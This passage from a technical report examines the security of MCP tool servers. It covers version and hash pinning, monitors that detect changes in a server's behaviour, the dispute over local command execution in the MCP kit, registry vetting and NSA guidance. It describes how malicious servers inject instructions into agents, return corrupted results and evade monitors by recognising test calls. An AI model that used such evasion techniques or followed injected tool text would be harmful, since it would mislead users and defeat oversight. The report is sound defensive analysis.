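Signatures are therefore most useful for handling updates. Reviewers should treat an unsigned release, or one signed with a new key, the same way as a move to a new host. A correctly signed release can go into the ordinary review queue. Installing signed releases automatically saves the user work but relies on the publisher staying honest and keeping the key safe.

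The table assumes that the user approved a harmless server and that the client enforces each check. The version pins include the package's hash.

| Change | Version pin | Definition hash | Signature | Host pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool definition | Local: catches it if the text is part of the package. Remote: no | Yes | Only if the publisher didn't sign the new text | No |
| New package version | Yes | Only if a definition changes too | Only if the publisher didn't sign the release | No |
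| Changed dependency | Only with a lock file | Only if a definition changes too | Only if the signature covers the dependencies | No |
| Remote address moved to another host | No | Only if the new host sends different definitions | Only if the new host can't supply definitions signed with the old key | Yes |
| New behaviour, same definition | Local: catches new code, but not old code that acts differently later. Remote: no | No | Local: only if the publisher didn't sign the new code. Remote: no | No |

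## Can monitoring detect a server whose definition stays the same but whose behaviour changes?

Suppose a company has approved a tool that converts units. Months later the tool's definition still has the same hash, but its code now returns wrong figures for some units, or returns the right figures and also copies a private file. Hash pinning can't detect either change because it checks only the definition, so the company has to observe what the tool does.

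Three kinds of evidence can help detect a change in behaviour. Test calls show whether the tool still gives the answers it gave at approval. The results of real calls show whether it has started returning anything unusual. A record of the server's process shows which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it connects. Test calls and real calls can reveal the wrong figures, but the copied file usually appears only in the process record. The company can get this record only for a server it runs itself.

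### Repeating test calls

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose recording a tool's answers at approval and asking some of the same questions again later.

When a tool is approved, the program generates valid calls from the tool's input schema. It tries boundary values, each permitted option, and calls with and without the optional arguments. It stores up to 512 of these calls and their answers as the tool's bank. Before storing an answer, it removes twelve fields that normally change with every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a fixed order.

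To check the tool later, the program secretly draws a random sample of calls from the bank, sends them to the tool and compares the new answers with the stored ones. Each comparison gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If one of an answer's four fields has changed, the number is 0.25. The average over the sample is the tool's distance from its approved behaviour.

ProbeID is designed mainly for registries where several tools have the same description and only one is genuine. It selects the tool with the smallest distance from the record, but refuses to choose if even that tool is too far away or if two tools are nearly tied. A company that monitors a single approved server needs only to check whether the distance is too large.

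### How many test calls are enough?

A sample can miss a change by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest tool is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n+k)/δ)

- m is the number of test calls sent to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry and k is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- γ is the behavioural gap, meaning how much farther from the record every wrong tool is, on average, than the genuine one.
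- δ is the accepted probability of choosing a wrong tool.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that a distance estimated from m random calls is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). With n + k candidates, the probability that any estimate is off by that much is at most n + k times as large. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap, the genuine tool must have the smallest estimated distance. Setting ε to γ/2 and the total probability to δ gives the bound.

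| Gap γ | Candidates | Test calls per candidate | Test calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 48 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 738 | 738 |

All rows use an error probability of 5%. In the last two rows, the company checks one server, and the formula gives the number of calls needed for a 95% chance of refusing a changed tool. Checking ten times as many candidates adds only 19 calls per candidate, but a gap one-fifth the size requires about 25 times as many calls.

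A converter that gives a completely wrong answer for one input in ten has a gap of only 0.1, and so does one that changes one field in ten in every answer. Counting any difference as 1 raises the second converter's gap to 1, but it can also raise false alarms if a tool's answers normally vary.

The bound assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that the record came from it, and that the test calls are independent random draws. It does not cover tools whose answers depend on earlier calls. If ProbeID may refuse to choose, 48 calls are still enough to limit its wrong choices in the first row, but it needs 192 to guarantee a choice. The 5% applies to all checks, including those that end in a refusal, so if ProbeID chose a tool in only a tenth of the checks, half of those choices could be wrong without breaking the bound.

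### What the test calls caught

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used recorded answers from real tools and created eight impostors for each tool, with the same description but altered or missing output. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Methods that relied on descriptions did little better than guessing, which would be right 11% of the time.

That figure comes from a test in which ProbeID had to make a choice after at most 12 test calls. When it could decline, under a refusal rule set according to the theory, it made a choice in only 15.3% of cases, all of them correct. The evaluation also excluded tools that could not be told apart from any impostor. A simple check for identical answers did as well as ProbeID's distance, so the benefit comes from testing behaviour rather than from ProbeID's way of comparing it.

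They then ran an agent on 16 tasks with and without ProbeID, using four servers that returned some false values after a rug pull. They replayed every call on the original servers to find out which values were false. The agent received at least one false value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The share of calls with false values fell from 6.3% (93 of 1,476) to 1.7% (20 of 1,159), and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. The benchmark rated all 16 tasks as successful with or without the false values, so a company that checks only whether its agent finishes the work would not have noticed them.

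All the remaining false values came from two tools. One answers questions about a tensor, a grid of numbers that the user has to create first, but the test calls referred to a tensor that did not exist. The other accepts batches of conversions, and the program could generate only seven different calls from its schema. Neither tool's change affected the answer to any test call in the bank, so both passed every check, however many calls ProbeID sent. A person who knows these tools could write better test calls by hand, though the bound would not cover a sequence that first creates a tensor.

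ProbeID did much better on the eight altered tools whose changes the bank could reach. With the check for identical answers, it accepted the altered tool in 15.4% of random samples of eight calls, 0.6% of samples of 32, and none of 64 or more. It never refused an original tool. Its own distance measure needed 512 calls, which can take minutes with a slow remote server, to get the same result. A version that uses the check for identical answers and stops as soon as the evidence is clear refused the altered tools after an average of 12.5 calls.

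### Ordinary tools change their answers too

Chen and colleagues tested how often real tools change by recording the answers of 59 tools on 16 published servers and repeating the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Although they kept the server versions fixed, the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

None of the seven changes was evidence of malice. Three weather tools had new content, and the distance for a tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation gradually rose from 0.10 to 1.00. The other three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers that provide them. The servers' version numbers were the same, but the installer could choose among several versions of a library, and the newer one worded its error messages differently. A lock file would have prevented this.

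If the same rate held for a company with 800 tools, about 95 would change their answers in eleven weeks. The estimate is rough, because 59 tools from 16 servers is a small sample and two groups of three changed for the same reason. It still suggests that a change in answers should usually lead to a review rather than an accusation. If the reviewer accepts the change, the company has to record new answers with the same care as the first.

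### Comparing live results with earlier ones

Monitoring real results requires no extra calls and covers the inputs the agent actually uses. But the client has no correct answer to compare with the result of a new question, so a monitor can only check whether the result resembles earlier ones.

*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIELD, a monitor of this kind. It learns what is normal from the results a server returns at the start of a session, while the server is still behaving well. It then checks each new result in up to three stages.

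SHIELD first checks a tool's result for missing content, such as an empty list where earlier results had entries. Next, it compares numbers, field names and the number of records with those in earlier results. Finally, a language model can compare the result with an earlier example and the user's task. If an alarm is serious enough, SHIELD sends the agent an error instead of the result. The headline evaluation results are based on the alarms from the first two stages.

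The test of SHIELD covered 360 tasks and six models. In each task, the server at first returned correct results and later returned corrupted ones, without changing its tool definitions. The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received a corrupted result. SHIELD lowered this rate to 42.7%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 70.9% to 48.1%.

| What the server changed | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
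|---|---|---|
| Removed instructions on how to handle sensitive data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Reversed the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifted values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Returned real data about the wrong company, place or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |

Real data about the wrong subject is hard to detect because it looks normal. SHIELD also did little for code repository tasks, where the success rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Results in these tasks are large and vary a lot, which makes a change harder to detect.

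The remaining 42.7% includes attacks in which a server withholds data. SHIELD detects these attacks but can't supply the missing data, so they still count as successful. Without them, the figure would be roughly 36%, assuming each type of attack had about the same number of sessions.

SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results. If those errors were independent, a session with ten honest results would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

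Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the honest phase makes the agent less cautious, but they don't establish this because they leave a comparison of different starting points to future work. A model may accept a plausible false figure just as readily on the first call. Models were more resistant to corrupted results designed to make them reveal secrets such as login keys. These succeeded at most 11.4% of the time, even without SHIELD. For this kind of server, false data seems to be the larger risk.

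### Using a model to judge behaviour

Fixed rules for what counts as unusual will miss some harmful behaviour. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision to a language model. Before the agent first uses a server, MCPShield makes test calls with invented data, and the model judges whether each result fits the tool's description. If the share of results judged not to fit exceeds a set limit, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model judges the server on all the results together.

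During real calls, MCPShield isolates the server and records what it does. The model later compares the accumulated records with examples of harmless behaviour to check whether the server's behaviour has drifted. This catches changes that happen after MCPShield's test calls.

In tests with 76 malicious servers and six models, agents without MCPShield resisted 10.05% of attacks on average, and agents with it resisted 95.30%. For rug pulls, the average rose from zero to about 90%, with individual models ranging from 78.5% (Kimi-K2) to 97.5% (DeepSeek V3.2). The published rates are consistent with a set of about 16 rug pulls, so a single server could change a result by six percentage points.

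These rates are much better than SHIELD's, but the two tests had different aims. Zhou and colleagues focus on harmful actions, such as reading or damaging files, by servers that the user runs. MCPShield can observe those actions, while SHIELD has access only to the results. With a remote server, MCPShield could not observe the server's actions either. Like other model judges, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection from the material it examines.

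### Watching the process on the machine

A program has to make a request to the operating system's kernel, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or makes a network connection. A malicious server can return a correct answer while it steals a file, but it still has to make system calls to steal it.

King and colleagues recorded system calls in 4,047 agent sessions, some malicious and some harmless. The attacks included credential theft, hidden commands, excessive use of the machine's resources and log tampering. Some came from altered tool servers, and others from files, web pages or the user's own request. The researchers trained or prompted ten detectors to distinguish malicious sessions from harmless ones. Some detectors also used application data, such as tool definitions and the agent's transcript.

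| Detector | Evidence | Recall | False positive rate | Score on unseen attack types | Score with a different agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | System calls and application data | 92.2% | 3.8% | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| TabPFN (neural network for tables) | System calls and application data | 91.7% | 4.0% | 0.874 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-80B, given examples | System calls and application data | 73.2% | 7.3% | 0.810 | 0.998 |
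| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls only | 98.1% | 2.6% | 0.922 | 0.849 |

The recall and false positive rates are for altered tool servers and attack types included in the detectors' examples. The scores in the last two columns measure ranking. A score of 0.922 means that a random malicious session gets a higher suspicion rating than a random harmless one 92.2% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The study gives no recall or false positive rates for unseen attack types, so it doesn't show how many of those attacks a company would catch or how many alarms it would get.

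The high score for Llama may depend partly on test details. The researchers had themselves written the attacks on the altered servers, and the model's input listed network addresses and temporary file names. When the researchers replaced most of these details with placeholders and retrained the detector, its score on unseen attack types fell from 0.922 to 0.759. The drop isn't due to memorisation alone, because the placeholders also hid useful information, such as where data went. The lower score is still a more cautious guide to performance elsewhere.

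Switching to a different agent reduced TabPFN's performance the most. TabPFN relied on the number of temporary files, which was never zero with the original agent but was zero in 57% of sessions with the new one. The default rules of Falco, a widely used monitor for Linux servers, flagged every session, malicious or not, because the agent routinely started command shells and wrote hidden temporary files. A company should therefore test a detector on its own agents before using it.

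As with text scanners, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. At the rates in the table, if 10,000 sessions included ten attacks, Llama would catch almost all ten but raise about 260 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. It also examines a session only after the session has ended, when stolen data may already have left.

System calls are most useful for detecting actions that the agent's transcript doesn't mention. For secret copying of data into logs, the detectors averaged 0.976 with system calls and 0.586 with application data. But neither kind of evidence reveals a server that returns false content, because the process behaves as usual. To catch both secret copying and false content, a company needs a process monitor and some check on the server's answers.

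### What can defeat a monitor, and what helps

A record of a server's normal behaviour is useless if the server was already malicious when the company made the record. ProbeID would then accept the malicious behaviour as correct, and SHIELD would learn it as normal. One way to get the expected answers from elsewhere is differential testing, an older method that Chen and colleagues build on. A tester gives independent programs the same inputs and looks for disagreements. This works well for unit conversion but not for a tool that is the only source of its data. Another option is a detector trained on attacks in other servers, which doesn't depend on this server's past.

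An attacker who waits until after approval to change a server's behaviour avoids detection at approval, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that the server's earlier, honest behaviour gives the defender a baseline for detecting the change. The defender has to keep that baseline, however. SHIELD learns a new one in each session, so if a server changed between two sessions, the second baseline would include the change. Storing the baseline from approval would avoid this.

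Comparison with a fixed record reveals gradual changes in behaviour, just as it reveals small edits to a definition. ProbeID uses a fixed record, but its threshold still allows for chance variation. In one test, a change affecting one input in twenty went undetected in 14 of 22 local tools, even when the program used the whole bank. Such a change gives an average distance of at most 0.05, which is below the 0.06 threshold for 512 calls. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same question, a single different answer is enough reason to investigate. Stricter tests that the researchers added after seeing these results caught the changes that affected inputs in the bank.

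Harm that occurs only with rare content is much harder to find by sampling. A tester needs 299 random calls for a 95% chance of encountering a change that affects one input in 100, and 2,995 calls for a change that affects one in 1,000. Live monitoring has the advantage because it is running when the rare input arrives. Code analysis may find the condition in advance if the reviewer has the code, and confinement limits the damage if both fail.

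A server may also behave well only when it recognises a test. In Chen and colleagues' live experiment, an altered tool gave the original answers to 90% of inputs. With 16 secret test calls, ProbeID still identified the genuine tool in 84% of trials. When the test calls were a fixed set that the altered tool could recognise, ProbeID never identified the genuine tool, but it gave no answer rather than a wrong one. Test calls should therefore be unpredictable and look like ordinary use. MCPShield flags its test calls as mock calls, which seems unwise if the server can read the flag.

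Test calls also don't stay secret, because the server receives each one and can remember it. In the agent experiment, ProbeID sent a tool's whole bank of test calls at each check, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't protect against an attacker who observes the calls and adapts. Sending a small sample from a large bank keeps the remaining calls secret for longer. For a local server, the company can also keep a copy of the approved version and run new test calls on it to get answers for comparison, as long as those answers don't depend on outside data that has since changed.

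Test calls can do harm, for example by sending an email or moving money. Chen and colleagues limit their calls to tools that only read data or to sandboxes, so the tools that can do the most damage are also the hardest to test. The tasks in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' study also involve reading rather than actions such as payments.

The postmark-mcp package would have been hard to detect with any of these monitors, because its results and network connections probably looked normal. A tester could have found the hidden recipient by running the server against a stand-in for the email service and reading the full request.

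## Who is responsible for review: the protocol, the registry, the client or the user?

MCP did not require anyone to test postmark-mcp before using it. The protocol leaves most decisions about review to client makers, who often pass them on to the user in a dialog.

### What the specification requires

The page on tools in the current specification, from Model Context Protocol, sets these duties:

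| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Server | MUST |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a call's arguments before sending them | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate results before the model receives them | Client | SHOULD |
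| Log tool use | Client | SHOULD |
| Notify subscribed clients of a changed tool list | Server | SHOULD |
| Ask the user again after a change | Nobody | No rule |

Most of the binding duties in the table fall on the server, which is the party under review, and a malicious server will ignore them. The client could protect the user from such a server, but most of its duties are only recommendations.

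The specification requires clients that connect over the web to reject certain tool definitions. A server can mark an argument for copying into a header of the web request, and the client must drop the tool if the header's name is malformed. No rule requires the client to drop a tool whose description contains instructions for the model to steal a private key.

The protocol could require clients to withhold a changed tool definition from the model until a person or a company policy accepts it. There are reasonable arguments for leaving consent to client makers instead. Some agents run with nobody present to answer a compulsory dialog, and a server can't check whether a client displayed one. But a company policy could cover unattended agents, and the protocol already has a MUST rule on how clients treat annotations, even though it can't check that either.

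The recommendation to keep a human in the loop is worded the same as in the first version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The Model Context Protocol changelog lists no new rule on consent or renewed approval, but two of its changes affect what a server can do without the user's knowledge.

A server can no longer send the client an unsolicited request for information. It must return the request as the reply to a tool call, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. The user can therefore connect a question, such as a request for a GitHub username, with something the agent was doing. The internet company Akamai counts unsolicited server prompts among the risks that the revision removes, but warns that the new interactive interfaces inside AI applications could help attackers phish users who trust the application.

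The other change concerns the credentials a client uses to identify itself to a login service. The client must store them under the identity of the service that issued them, must not use them with another service, and must register again if the service changes. These rules resemble a host pin, and they are mandatory. The protocol can therefore require a client to react to a change, but it does so for login services and not for tools.

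### Annotations and skipped prompts

Client makers can reduce the number of dialogs by using annotations to decide when to ask the user. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a client might automatically approve tools marked read-only from trusted servers and ask for confirmation for tools marked destructive. According to MCP Blog (2026), at least one client already runs read-only tools without asking.

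The server writes its own annotations, so a malicious server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. The rule against trusting annotations protects against this only if the client can reliably decide which servers to trust, and the specification's rules on tools don't provide a way to do that.

An accurate annotation can mislead too. A tool that fetches web pages is correctly labeled "read-only" because it changes nothing, but an agent can still leak data by putting it in the address it requests. If the client skips the approval prompt for such a tool, the user loses the chance to stop the leak.

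Several proposals would add more useful labels. Model Context Protocol's list of proposals includes one draft on trust and sensitivity and another on checks before a call, but neither is in the July changelog. Such labels would help with honest servers, because a scanner would no longer have to guess from a description whether a tool returns outside text. A malicious server could still omit or falsify the labels.

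### What registries check

The official registry does little vetting and stores no tool definitions, so a listing there does not show that anyone reviewed the server's tools.

Other directories seem little better. The security company OX Security submitted a test payload to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it, according to Tom's Hardware. The test doesn't measure how soon the registries would have removed a real malicious package or how many people would have installed it first.

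SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub was an exception in OX's tests and cites this as proof that security checks at installation are possible. OX advises users to install only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. That should reduce the risk from impostors, but a check made when a server is listed can't cover what the publisher does afterwards.

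### What clients show and when they ask again

Clients differ in what they show users and how often they request approval. Codex CLI shows full tool definitions, Claude Desktop requests approval before each call unless the user turns this off, and Cursor now requests approval again whenever a server's configuration entry changes.

However, Cursor's prompt depends on that entry, and a server can send new tool descriptions while the entry stays the same. A user who has seen the prompt appear after a space was added might reasonably but wrongly expect it to appear after a description is rewritten.

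Few people use optional protections. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that removes all tools not marked as read-only, but Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team estimates that only about 17% of users turn it on, according to the MCP Blog. In the Pacman case, this mode would have stopped the agent from opening the public pull request that leaked the data. Client makers who want most users to have a protection need to make it the default.

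### The dispute over local commands

The most public argument about responsibility began in April 2026 with OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It concerns how clients start local servers. To start one, an application passes a command to the official MCP software development kit, which runs it on the machine.

OX found that the kit runs any command it receives, even one that doesn't start a tool server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes how the researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an agent that let users set up their own servers. They entered an ordinary system command instead of one that starts a server. The interface returned an error, but the command had already run.

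OX calls this a systemic flaw. Tens of thousands of developers build on the kit, and each has to realise independently that a settings field can give a stranger control of the machine, which many didn't. OX lists ten affected products and says it ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. Correcting the products one at a time is slow, and OX marks only three of the ten as patched. A change in the kit would protect every product built on it. OX suggests that the kit run only commands from a fixed manifest or an approved list.

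OX's larger figures need more caution. Its counts of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances describe the possible reach of the problem, not systems that OX broke into. OX also sells a product that detects the pattern.

Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". In an earlier reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the company called the design "a secure default". The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two software libraries that use MCP, also declined to treat the issue as a flaw in their code.

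The best argument for this position is that the function's whole purpose is to start a program. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO compares it to npm install, which also runs other people's code. The application controls who may fill in the field, so it can distinguish a command from the machine's owner from one sent by a stranger, which the kit can't do.

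One of OX's cases also weakens part of its proposal. The agent framework Upsonic had a list of approved commands, but an attacker could bypass it through the arguments to npm and npx, programs that download and run packages. A list of permitted programs is therefore not enough. A manifest that specifies the exact command, including its arguments, would be stricter.

### Does the user really give permission?

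Anthropic's reply depends on the user seeing the change and being able to refuse it. In OX's table, four of the ten products accepted commands through a web interface without a login. An attacker can submit a command to these products, and the machine's operator is never asked to approve it.

The reply fits code editors better, because their users do edit configuration files. But OX reports that a prompt injection could make Windsurf, the only code editor among the ten, run a command without any action by the user. OX also names Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that attacks on them required some user interaction. For those four, Anthropic's description of the process is at least partly right.

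Users can give permission without knowing what a server will do. Cursor's users once approved only a server's name, not the command behind it. Even a dialog that shows the full command accurately gives the user little information if the command just downloads a package and starts it. Someone installing postmark-mcp could have read the whole command without learning about the hidden recipient.

Anthropic's argument therefore works as a defence of the kit when an editor displays the exact command and waits for an answer. It doesn't work for web products, where the person with the most to lose isn't asked. The explicit "dangerous mode" that OX proposed would suit those products. Developers could still accept commands from users, but only by switching this mode on, and a code reviewer could search for the switch. Anthropic instead updated its security policy to advise caution and state that developers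 are responsible for securing their code.

### Which party can stop which attack

The dispute is hard to settle partly because several parties could have prevented the same attack. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning responsibility by dividing an MCP system into six layers: the model provider, the host application, the client's software kit, the server, the network, and the registry with its supply chain. Each attack gets a primary layer, the earliest where someone has enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer that should contain the damage if the first defence fails.

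A registry can't prevent shadowing, because it has no record of which servers a user has combined. The application is the first place where all the definitions are together, so it should check them. If the operator of a remote server changes the code behind an unchanged definition, nobody else can see the change in advance, so the defence has to come later, from limits on the data the agent sends and checks on the results.

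Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped published defences onto the layers and found that most deal with individual tools. Few protect the host application, the network or the registry. Two of these gaps match weaknesses described above, since registries accept packages with little vetting and applications rarely ask for approval again after a tool changes.

The researchers assigned the layers by judging who controls what, and did not measure how often attacks occur or succeed. Their map of defences shows only whether a defence exists, so the tool layer may look well covered because it has many scanners, even though some of them miss most attacks.

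### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency's AI Security Center issued its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, on 20 May 2026. The guidance criticises "poor approval workflows" and says that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. Users often don't learn of these changes, whether harmful or not.

Its advice is mostly for organisations that run MCP systems:

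- Choose maintained projects, and apply the strictest available code audit to them.
- Run servers locally when they process private data, in a sandbox and with few permissions.
- Send outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only specified addresses.
- Log every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of servers and their versions, and scan the network for unauthorised ones.

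The sandbox is an essential part of the advice on local servers, which otherwise run with the user's privileges.

The NSA also recommends adding digital signatures and expiry times to MCP messages. These would stop an outsider from altering a message or resending it later, but not a malicious server, which can sign its own messages. For tool output, the guidance suggests keyword scanning among other filters, but the results of pattern scanners on tool definitions give little reason to expect much from keyword scanning.

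The guidance identifies the lack of re-approval after a tool changes as a problem, but it does not recommend that client makers add it. A company that follows all the advice would have records for investigating a rug pull and a proxy that might limit the damage, but its users could still receive the changed tool definition without warning.

### Who would pay for better checks

Registries, client makers and companies could each close some of these gaps. The cost often falls on someone other than the person who benefits.

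| Proposal | Who bears the cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Registries store the tool definitions for every version | The registry operator, and publishers who have to supply them | The code changes behind the same definition |
| A move to another host counts as a new release that needs approval | Publishers who migrate, and whoever approves the move | A new owner takes over the same host |
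| Registries or security companies publish signed scan results | Whoever scans each new version, and honest publishers with false alarms | The scanner misses an attack |
| All of a company's tool traffic passes through a gateway | The company | A local server acts outside the protocol |

Storing definitions would take little space, since the whole official registry would have some 350,000 of them at about 16 tools per server. Collecting them is harder, because the operator has to start unknown packages in a sandbox or rely on what publishers submit. With a public copy, a client could check a server's tool list before the first approval, when it has no pinned definitions to compare against. The comparison would reveal a server that shows reviewers one definition and users another, although clients would have to allow for accounts that are allowed to see only some of the tools.

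Treating a new host as a new release would add little work, because few servers move. Publishers with good reasons to migrate would have to wait for their users' approval, so they might run both addresses for a while.

Signed scan results would let every company that uses the same version of a tool server share one analysis instead of repeating it. The signed record should include a hash of the scanned files, the scanner's version and the date, so that a client can reject a result for different code. But the signature proves only who ran the scan. Everyone who relies on the same scan shares its mistakes, and an attacker with access to the scanner can revise a package until it passes.

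Gateways have become easier to build. Since the July revision, a web request to a tool server must state the method and the tool's name in its headers. Model Context Protocol (2026) says that servers therefore don't need deep packet inspection at the gateway, which means the gateway can route each message without reading its body. The gateway could also use the headers to block a forbidden tool. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) goes further and says the revision turns a gateway into a policy enforcement point.

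A gateway can enforce rules about which tools an agent may call without reading complete messages. To pin tool definitions or look for private data in arguments, it has to read the complete messages, and then it holds much of the company's sensitive traffic in one place. The NSA says that proxies that understand MCP are still limited and advises caution, especially with sensitive data.

A network gateway also misses local servers, because their messages to the client usually stay on the user's machine. The company can wrap each local server in a program that forwards its messages, or run the servers centrally. A wrapper receives only protocol messages, so a malicious server could still read a file and open its own connection unless a sandbox prevented it.

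Individual developers and small companies rarely have a gateway or a security team. They depend on the default settings of the client they install and on whether its maker follows the protocol's optional recommendations.
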